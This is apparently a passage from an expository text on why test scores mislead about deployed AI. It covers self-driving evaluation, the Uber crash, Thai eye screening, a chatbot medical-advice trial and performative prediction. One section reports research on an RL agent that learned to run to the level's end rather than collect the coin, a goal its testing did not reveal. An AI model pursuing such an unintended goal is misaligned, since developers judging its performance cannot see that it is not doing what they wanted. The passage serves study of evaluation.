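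The two results are compatible. After the first removal, the training data could still contain many drawings, though none very close to the test images, while after the second it contained almost none. CLIP seems to need training on drawings in general to recognise a drawing of a dog, but not on a nearly identical drawing. "Illusion" fairly describes the scientific claim that CLIP can handle styles absent from its training data. For somebody who wants software to sort drawings, it matters less whether the model generalised to a new style or learned that style from the web.

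### What has scale solved?

Training on a large part of the web has made many shifts harmless by bringing the new kinds of input into the training data. It can't be expected to help with inputs that are scarce on the web, such as tissue slides stained in one hospital's laboratory. It also doesn't remove a misleading cue that the training pictures share. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that models of every size tested, up to large foundation models, used a watermark as a cue for ImageNet's "carton" class. Adding a transparent watermark to the test pictures lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

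Newer vision-language models have shown similar weaknesses. The best model tested in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored 37.9% on a benchmark built around misleading cues. Later models may do better, and a benchmark made up of such cases can't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. A developer who relies on a broad model still has to check which cues it uses on the inputs it will receive. Scale has made this harder in one respect, because most developers don't know what is in a web-sized training set, so they can't tell which inputs are new to the model.

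## If a system perceives correctly, will it act correctly?

Suppose a developer has checked which cues a model uses, and the model recognises nearly everything it will meet in deployment. That is enough for a program that only sorts photographs, but a self-driving car that recognises a cyclist must also respond sensibly, and a recognition test doesn't measure how it responds.

### From sensors to brakes

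A conventional self-driving system works in stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

In many newer "end-to-end" systems, one network turns camera images directly into a planned path, but a separate controller usually still has to follow that path. *Beyond Planning* (2026) points out that these controllers assume a smooth, feasible path and a known vehicle, while an end-to-end planner's path can include sudden jumps in speed and can change from one moment to the next.

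Researchers often score perception on its own. The usual measure, average precision, combines the share of detections that are real objects with the share of real objects that the detector finds. Every object counts the same, so missing a parked car far behind lowers the score as much as missing a child who is stepping off the kerb. The cost to the driver is different. Let $z$ be the true scene, $\hat z$ the scene as perceived, $\pi$ the planner, and $C(a, z)$ the cost of action $a$ in the true scene. The cost of a perception error is

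$$C(\pi(\hat z), z) - C(\pi(z), z)$$

This is zero if the planner would have done the same thing without the error, as when a detector mistakes a motorcyclist for a cyclist and the car slows down for both. It also depends on $\pi$, which average precision leaves out.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues tested how much this matters in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained eight lidar detectors and saved a copy of each halfway through training and at the end. They put each of the 16 copies into the same driving system, changing only the detector, and ran it on 36 routes with dense traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. The table gives the absolute value of each measure's correlation with the driving score.

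| Measure of detection | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision, weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

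The two measures based on the planned path compare the plan made from the detected objects with the plan made from the true ones. They were the worst at predicting collisions, although one would expect them to be the best because they ignore errors that don't change the plan. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, which also rewards progress.

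So detection scores are a good guide to driving here, and they take about four minutes to compute, compared with three days for a full set of simulated drives. The ranking of the measures is much less certain. With 16 detectors, a rough 95% interval for the top correlation runs from 0.62 to 0.95, and including half-trained detectors probably made all the correlations stronger. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner. They found that better detection improves driving when the planner stays the same, but they didn't test how well a car drives with a good detector and a poor planner.

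### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In open-loop evaluation, a planner proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and the score typically measures how close that path is to the human driver's. The recording continues as the human drove, whatever the planner proposed. In closed-loop evaluation, the car follows the planner's path, and the planner has to handle whatever situation results.

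Open-loop evaluation is the ordinary held-out test applied to driving. It is cheap and repeatable, and it uses recordings of real traffic. But human drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) learns from these recordings, the car it controls will sooner or later drift a little. That situation was rare in its training data, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings. Unlike in the earlier examples of distribution shift, the deployment distribution $Q$ here depends on which model the developer chooses, because the policy's actions affect which situations the car meets next.

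Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $e$ per step in the situations that the expert meets, the trip lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs at most 1. In the worst case the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so a first mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected extra cost is at most

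$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2} \le e\,T^2$$

If the policy recovers at once, each mistake costs only one step and the expected total is at most $eT$.

Suppose a policy errs on 1% of its decisions ($e = 0.01$) and drives for ten seconds at ten decisions per second ($T = 100$). Then $eT = 1$, while $eT^2 = 100$, which is every step of the trip. The quadratic bound is loose. If mistakes are independent, a policy that never recovers from its first mistake will spend about 37 of the 100 steps in error, on average. That is still 37 times as many as for a policy that recovers, although both are right 99% of the time on held-out recordings. Doubling the length of the trip doubles $eT$ and quadruples $eT^2$.

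*AutoE2E* (2026) describes a model trained on recorded driving that hit nothing in five simulated scenes but left the road in four of them, within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking over. Its developers traced the problem to one input, the car's recent rate of turning. In recorded driving, a car that is turning usually keeps turning, so this input predicts the human's path well. When the model was driving, a slight accidental turn fed back into it and produced a bigger one. When the developers replayed the scenes with that input set to zero, the planned direction stayed within about 2° of straight, even at points where the live car had drifted 5° to 10° off its lane. They had not yet repeated the live drive with the input removed.

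The standard remedy is to train on the policy's own mistakes. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this in 2011, called DAgger. The policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and retrains. If mistakes are recoverable, the total error then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

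*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training on corrections can improve driving without any change to the vision network. It started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions, and retrained only the layers that plan. After training on human recordings alone, the system scored zero in 91 of 433 simulated test scenes, mostly because it left the road or the route. The researchers then let it drive through other scenes, and a program with access to the map computed a path back to the lane from wherever it ended up. Training on these corrections reduced the number of zero scores to about 35. Imitating the human recordings of the same scenes, without corrections, made an earlier version worse. Those recordings show what a human did at a place and time that the system had not reached.

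Gao and colleagues chose their design using these 433 scenes, so the final figure probably slightly overstates the system's performance, though a version of the system came third on the hidden test of a public competition. The gain was confined to steering. Failures to stay on the road or the route fell from 56 to 16, while at-fault collisions with something in front stayed at 15.

### Planners that know where everything is

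When a camera-based system drives badly, it might have misread the images. The simulator nuPlan rules out that explanation because it gives the planner a map and the position, heading and speed of the objects around the car, all taken from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) used nuPlan to compare learned planners with a simple formula.

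The formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, dates from 2000. The car follows the centre of its lane and accelerates at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front, $s^*$ a safe gap, $a$ the highest acceleration allowed and $\delta$ an exponent set by hand. On an empty road the car speeds up until it nears $v_0$. If the gap becomes smaller than $s^*$, the expression is negative and the car brakes.

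Each nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds, and scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score rewards a predicted path close to the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards staying on the road, avoiding at-fault collisions, making progress, keeping to the speed limit and driving comfortably. Other vehicles either react to the car or repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Open loop |
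|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 44 | 45 | 76 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 54 | 57 | 82 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned, new) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, new) | 92 | 93 | 44 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learned corrections, new) | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replay of the human's own drive | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Every learned planner scored higher than the formula in open loop and lower in closed loop. The planner with the best open-loop score, PDM-Open, receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other vehicles. In one scenario illustrated by Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open predicts a path along the human's lane, but after half a second of controlling the car it starts to extrapolate its own errors and eventually leaves the road. The formula picks a different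 lane from the human's, which is safe, but it loses most of its open-loop score as a result.

PDM-Closed tries the formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates all 15 combinations and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid drives in exactly the same way, because it adds learned corrections only to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller never uses. Those corrections nearly double the open-loop score, from 44 to 84. Applying them to the whole path raised the open-loop score by another three points but lowered the closed-loop score with reactive traffic to 58.

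Perception errors can't explain any of these failures, but the size of the gap may be partly an artefact of the simulator. PDM-Closed chooses between its proposals with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own scoring, and the learned planners had no such formula. PDM-Closed also never changes lanes. The replayed vehicles ignore the car, and the reactive ones are unrealistically passive. Objects can appear suddenly in front of a car that gets ahead of the human's recorded drive.

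### Planners that hardly use their cameras

An end-to-end planner can have the opposite problem, scoring well in open-loop tests even when its cameras fail. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. They tampered with one input at a time to VAD, a published planner that receives camera images and the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning.

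| Input | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that hit something | Planned paths that hit a kerb | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| Half the true speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |

The system detected nothing when it was given blank images, but its planned paths were on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. They were nearly three metres further away when it was given perfect images and the wrong speed. A small network that received only the car's own motion and a driving command, with no images, planned paths that were on average 0.35 metres from the human's.

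This is because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is nearly always right, so a model can use the car's own motion as a shortcut. But Li and colleagues somewhat overstate how little the blank images mattered. With blank images, the share of planned paths that hit something rose by more than half, as did the share that hit a kerb. The cameras did help in the minority of cases where going straight is dangerous, but this barely changed the average distance.

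Adding another measure doesn't always help, because developers can improve one number while worsening another that nobody reports. UniAD, an end-to-end planner, adjusts its planned path at the last step to avoid other road users. The adjustment reduced the collision rate of planned paths from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share of paths that hit a kerb rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### How much of the gap is vision?

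*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the causes. It took planners that other groups had trained on recorded or simulated drives, ran them in closed loop in one simulator, and looked for two reasons why scores might fall. Observational shift means that the new simulator's images differ from the training images, so the network extracts worse information from them. Objective mismatch means that training rewards the wrong thing, because it judges a planned path as though the car would follow it to the end and other road users would not react. In use, the car follows only the first part of the path before planning again, and its choices affect what happens next.

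The researchers isolated observational shift by keeping the drive fixed and changing only the images. The planned paths became much less accurate. The researchers then trained a network to translate the planner's internal features between the two kinds of image, which recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Several of these planners generate a number of candidate paths and choose one with a learned score. To measure objective mismatch, Zhao and colleagues compared the results of this choice with the results when the simulator's own scoring rule chose instead. The difference became much larger once a drive lasted longer than the planned path. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores also fell as drives got longer. The researchers conclude that observational shift is largely recoverable and that objective mismatch is the main source of the gap.

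The proposed remedy does not require retraining the planner. It translates the image features, replaces the learned score with one computed only as far ahead as the planned path extends, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. The table gives driving scores out of 100 over eight seconds.

| Driver | Driving score | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 91.1 | |
| openpilot | 64.8 | |
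| RAP | 52.1 | 80.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| DrivoR | 42.8 | |
| UniAD | 31.0 | |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 61.5 |

RAP and DrivoR had reported results at or near human level on NAVSIM, a leading open-loop benchmark. DiffusionDriveV2, a version of DiffusionDrive with further training on open-loop rewards, does better than the original on NAVSIM but much worse here.

A planner can get a low driving score without crashing often. RAP scored 95.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with the human's 98.2. It lost far more by completing only 71% of its routes and by leaving the drivable area.

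These experiments don't fully separate perception errors from planning errors. The simulator's scoring rule uses the exact position of every object. If a planner's learned score picks a bad path, the cause may be poor judgement about consequences or a misread scene, and this comparison could count both as objective mismatch. The remedy also assumes an accurate map and known speeds for other vehicles. It chooses paths using the same components that make up the driving score, so some of its improvement comes from optimizing for the test. With the remedy, RAP's score for comfort relative to its recent motion fell from 92.8 to 46.2. The study took place entirely in simulation, and the same people measured the problem and proposed the remedy. nuPlan is stronger evidence that planning fails on its own, because its planners had the true positions from the start.

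### Can an open-loop score still rank planners?

A score that doesn't predict how well a car will drive might still show which of two planners is better, as ImageNet accuracy did for image classifiers on many new test sets. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA with reactive traffic.

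The older kind of open-loop score, distance from the human's path, did not reliably predict closed-loop driving. Across seven methods, the rank correlation between the two was −0.36. A useful distance score should correlate negatively, since a smaller distance is better, but a correlation this weak could easily be chance. NAVSIM's score instead checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision or leave the road, then gives credit for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. Across the eight methods with complete results, its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive score was 0.90.

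NAVSIM ranked three of the 28 possible pairs of methods in the opposite order to Bench2Drive. SafeDrive, for example, was third of eight on NAVSIM, with the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but only fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues think its caution explains the drop. A plan that is slightly slow for four seconds loses very little on NAVSIM, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Of the four parts of NAVSIM's score they compared, progress was the best predictor of closed-loop driving, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions was the worst, at 0.45. Seven of the eight methods scored between 97.8 and 98.6 for avoiding collisions, which left too little variation to predict much, so the low figure doesn't mean collisions are unimportant.

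The correlation is based on only eight methods, so a rough 95% interval for it is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.98. The same model's Bench2Drive score can also vary by about five points between runs, and the methods differ in their sensors, networks and training data.

This result and BridgeSim's mostly measure different things, although they seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues looked at whether designs that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the other. Zhao and colleagues ran particular trained networks in a simulator with unfamiliar images. The ranking of designs can hold up fairly well across benchmarks even if the scores of particular networks collapse in an unfamiliar simulator. Gao and colleagues also found evidence of a collapse. DrivoR had the highest score on the first version of NAVSIM, 93.7, but scored only 0.35 out of 1 in their closed-loop scenes. Their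 own system, Lao Siji, scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.91 in closed loop. Lao Siji had trained in that simulator and DrivoR hadn't, so much of the closed-loop difference may come from unfamiliar images.

A NAVSIM score is therefore some evidence about which of two designs to develop further, but poor evidence that either is ready to drive. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating such scores as a proxy and backing up any claim with at least one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

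### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report (2019) gives a more complicated account of the crash than the common description of it as a failure to see her.

Uber's self-driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so she was roughly 110 metres away. At Uber's limit for hard braking, 7 metres per second squared, a car at that speed can stop in about 28 metres.

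The system then labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. These errors alone need not have mattered, since a car should avoid all of these.

The changing labels mattered because the system discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it couldn't use the pedestrian's steady movement across the road to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane. The design also did not allow for people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 23 metres away.

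Uber was worried about false alarms, so it built in a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre to let the system check the hazard or the human operator take over. By the end of that second, full braking could no longer prevent the crash. In that situation, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

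A detection test that checked only whether the system had found an object would have counted Herzberg as found. A classification test would have recorded an error, but no test of single images could have revealed that a change of label erased the system's record of her path. The investigators said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety management. Better perception would still have helped prediction, because a system that recognised a pedestrian at once and kept that label would have had a continuous track.

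### The right skills for the wrong goal

In every case so far, the system had a clear task and did it badly. A system can also become skilled at something its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with a computer game called CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a level full of obstacles and gets the reward for touching a coin.

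During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching that end earned the same reward in every level. Testing on thousands of held-out levels from the same generator would not have distinguished the two goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies as skilfully as before.

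Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but it pursues the wrong goal. It is a form of underspecification, since the training data did not determine which goal the agent would learn. When compounding error makes a car drift off the road, the failure is visible, but somebody who judged the CoinRun agent by how well it moved would see nothing wrong. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, so the problem is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it.

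The experiment doesn't prove that the agent saw the coin and ignored it. An agent that never needs to recognise coins may not learn to, in which case its perception is incomplete as well. "Goal" may also be too strong a word for a habit of running to the right. Neither point matters much for testing, because the agent scored highly on held-out levels while not doing what its developers wanted.

### Is perception still the hardest part?

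In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, distinguishes uncertainties that are part of a system's model of the world, which the system can reason about, from uncertainties about things the model leaves out entirely. An ordinary classifier trained on a fixed list of classes has to choose one of them for whatever it is shown, even an object that belongs to none of them. Dietterich was writing about AI in general, but the problem is acute on a road, where there is no end to the things that might turn up.

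Planning depends on getting this uncertainty right. Suppose hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing. The car should then slow down whenever there is more than a 0.01% chance that doing so will prevent it from hitting someone who steps out. If perception passes on only its best guess, "stationary object", the planner can't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten chance, and better planning rules can't recover the missing information.

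The driving studies support this view. In nuPlan, where the planner knows the positions of the objects around it, a few hand-written rules scored 93 with replayed traffic, one point less than replaying the human driver's recorded drive. If planning is that easy with perfect information, most of the difficulty must be in getting the information. And when Schreier and colleagues kept the planner the same, cars with better detectors had far fewer collisions.

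But a planner with the right information can still misuse it. The learned planners in nuPlan scored between 44 and 73 in closed loop with the same object data that the rules had. Gao and colleagues' system allows an even closer comparison. Its vision network estimates the position and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a simple rule uses that estimate to limit the car's speed. The system had at-fault front collisions in 15 scenes with the rule and 76 without it, although the estimate was still available. When the researchers sent the planned path directly to the controller, the car spun out of control in 32 scenes, because the plan sometimes called for more braking than the brakes could deliver and the controller steered to compensate.

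This is enough to reject the idea that accurate perception guarantees good driving. Whether perceiving or acting is harder remains open, because the tests contain little of what worries Dietterich. Simulators built from recorded drives include only objects that somebody recorded, and nuPlan also supplies their positions. A score of 93 on nuPlan doesn't show how the same rules would handle an object missing from the data it supplies.

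Developers can still find out which stage was responsible for a particular failure by rerunning the scene with the true object positions in place of the detector's output. If the car still crashes, a better detector would not have helped. If it doesn't, they can make the detector more accurate or make the planner more cautious about the detector's errors, but the rerun doesn't show which would be easier.

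## What changes when people use the system and respond to it?

Unlike a self-driving car, which carries out its own plans, many models only advise a person, who decides what to do in a workplace with its own equipment, routines and queues. If $h$ is how the person combines a case $x$ with the model's output $f(x)$ to reach a decision, the result depends on $h(x, f(x))$. A test set measures only $f$, and only on cases that somebody has already turned into inputs the model can use.

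### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which may cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country has only about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere for review, a process that can take up to ten weeks. Google Health built a deep-learning system that recognised signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

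In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses.

Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse poor ones, because a blur or a dark patch might hide signs of disease. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the system refused more than a fifth of their images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%. Accuracy on the remaining images doesn't account for these refusals. If a system refuses 21% of images and is right about 95% of the others, it gives a correct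 answer for only $0.79 \times 0.95 \approx 75\%$ of all images.

When the system refused an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a refused image looked healthy, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload every image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

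A larger or more varied set of labelled photographs wouldn't have exposed all of these problems, because none of them is a wrong diagnosis. The right threshold for refusing an image depends partly on how much of a burden a referral places on the patient, which is greater where the nearest specialist is far away. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the refused images alongside the patients' medical records, and patients travelled only if they needed to.

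### Accuracy that held up

Paisan Raumviboonsuk, one of Beede's co-authors, was also first author of a study in which the same kind of screening did very well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested a deep-learning system in live use at nine Thai primary care sites, with 7,651 patients in the analysis. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the system could be compared directly with them on sight-threatening disease.

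| | Deep-learning system | Retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the system found significantly more of the serious cases. Laboratory accuracy of over 90% was therefore a good guide to accuracy in the clinic, but it did not predict the problems with refusals and referrals, which accuracy does not measure.

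The good result also has limits. The researchers excluded patients if they couldn't photograph either eye. They still referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, some for disease and others for poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Because specialists checked every image, the study doesn't show what would have happened to patients who relied on the system alone.

Google's breast-screening system seems to be a second case. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, a newsletter article, reports that a follow-up study reproduced earlier findings on old mammograms, where the system had higher sensitivity than the first human reader and lower but statistically equivalent specificity. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a deployment at 12 London screening sites in which the system processed real mammograms without affecting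 anyone's care. The researchers could check for distribution shift and adjust the system's alert threshold to local conditions, but such a trial can't show how radiologists would respond to the system's advice.

### Medical advice for the public

In Thailand, a trained nurse operated the system. A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in February 2026, tested what happens when members of the public consult a language model by themselves.

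Doctors helped to write ten medical scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 volunteers to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. The control group could use any other method, and most used a search engine. The volunteers had to say what they thought was wrong and what they would do about it, such as call a doctor or go to urgent care. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

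The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using a search engine identified it in more than 40% of cases, a statistically significant advantage. The models alone chose the right course of action in about 56% of cases, compared with about 44% for people using them. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that on this measure, too, the chatbots didn't help people make better decisions than other methods.

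Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, told Science News that people tend to reveal details gradually. Some participants then ignored a correct diagnosis.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice people received. Two volunteers had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get immediate help. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

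Some made-up numbers show how modest losses could add up to a result like this. Suppose people pass on the essential facts 60% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time when it has them, and people accept a correct answer 60% of the time. If nobody reaches the right answer in any other way, the share who do is

$$0.60 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 34\%$$

A perfect model would raise this to only 36%. If people passed on the essential facts 90% of the time, it would rise to 51% with no change in the model's medical knowledge.

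The fall from 95% to 35% slightly exaggerates what went wrong, because the models and the people had different tasks. A model tested alone received the full written scenario. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". In a real consultation, the doctor's questions turn a patient's story into a case that can guide the next step, but in a benchmark case that work has already been done. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because both groups of volunteers had the same task. It is also more relevant to anyone deciding whether to offer the public a chatbot. But the volunteers were only acting out a scenario. Someone who really has the headache can answer questions that the script doesn't cover, but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well.

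### Have newer models closed the gap?

The three models were among the best available in late 2024 and are now well out of date. No one seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and human participants.

The closest evidence is indirect. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The models did 6.4 percentage points better when the cases were written as patient-style messages than when they were in an exam format, which suggests that exam scores can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. But no people took part, so the study doesn't test whether patients would supply the right facts or follow the advice. Bean and colleagues had warned about this problem after finding that neither benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the problems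 that real users had.

Better models could still help by asking better questions. A model that responded to "terrible headache" by asking how suddenly it started would learn a detail the user had left out. That is a different skill from answering a complete question, and a high score on complete questions is weak evidence that a model has it.

The users' background also seems to matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, students with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know better than most people which findings matter, and they can judge whether a suggested diagnosis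 fits. The trial shows that a language model can help some users a great deal, but its tasks, models and cases differed from those in the Oxford trial, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the users' training.

### How common is the pattern?

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases where they argue that systems scored well on benchmarks but were not very useful in practice: nine from education, six from software engineering, nine from healthcare and four from law. They conclude that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is systematic.

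The cases can't show how often the gap occurs. Mondal and Bhardwaj state no search method or rule for including a case, and they present the collection as documented examples of divergence. A deployment that matched its test results, like Raumviboonsuk and colleagues' eye screening, would not have belonged in it. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose deployments without regard to their outcomes and count the failures.

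The evidence behind the cases is also uneven. In one case, AI-written summaries "plausibly" harm students' memory because other research has found that people remember more when they have to recall things for themselves. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody in that case measured a deployed system falling short of its benchmark. The entry for Epic's sepsis model describes its performance in outside validation as high or reasonable, although the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, as the main text correctly states. The number of cases also varies within the paper, from 24 to 28.

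The collection is more useful as a catalogue of ways a score can mislead. In one of its best-documented cases, an algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score, so predicted cost was a poor measure of their need. A test of how well the algorithm predicted cost couldn't have revealed this bias. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

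Someone may also finish a task faster with an AI assistant but become worse at doing it alone. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore propose measuring utility, the change in what a person can do because of the system, and comparing the person alone, the system alone and the two together. If people lose skills, $h$ changes over time even though $f$ stays the same, and a later comparison could give a different result from the first.

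### When people react to the model

People other than the model's users may change their behaviour because of its output, which changes the data the model receives. When a bank introduces a filter that blocks suspicious payments, fraudsters make their payments look less suspicious. Students who learn that a program grades essays partly by length write longer essays.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave this a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when somebody deploys that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the distribution that it brings about:

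$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Here $Z$ is an example and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on it. The bank's test examples were collected while an older model $\theta_{\text{old}}$ was in use, so a clean test of a new model $\theta$ estimates its expected loss under $D(\theta_{\text{old}})$ rather than under $D(\theta)$. As with other distribution shifts, more test examples from that period would not correct this.

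A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data that it brings about itself:

$$\theta_{\text{S}} \in \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{S}})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{\text{O}} \in \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

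To check whether a model is stable, the developer compares it with alternatives on data collected while that model is in use, so the distribution stays fixed. Checking whether it is optimal requires evaluating each alternative on the data that would result from deploying that alternative, so the distribution can change from one candidate to the next.

### A fraud filter

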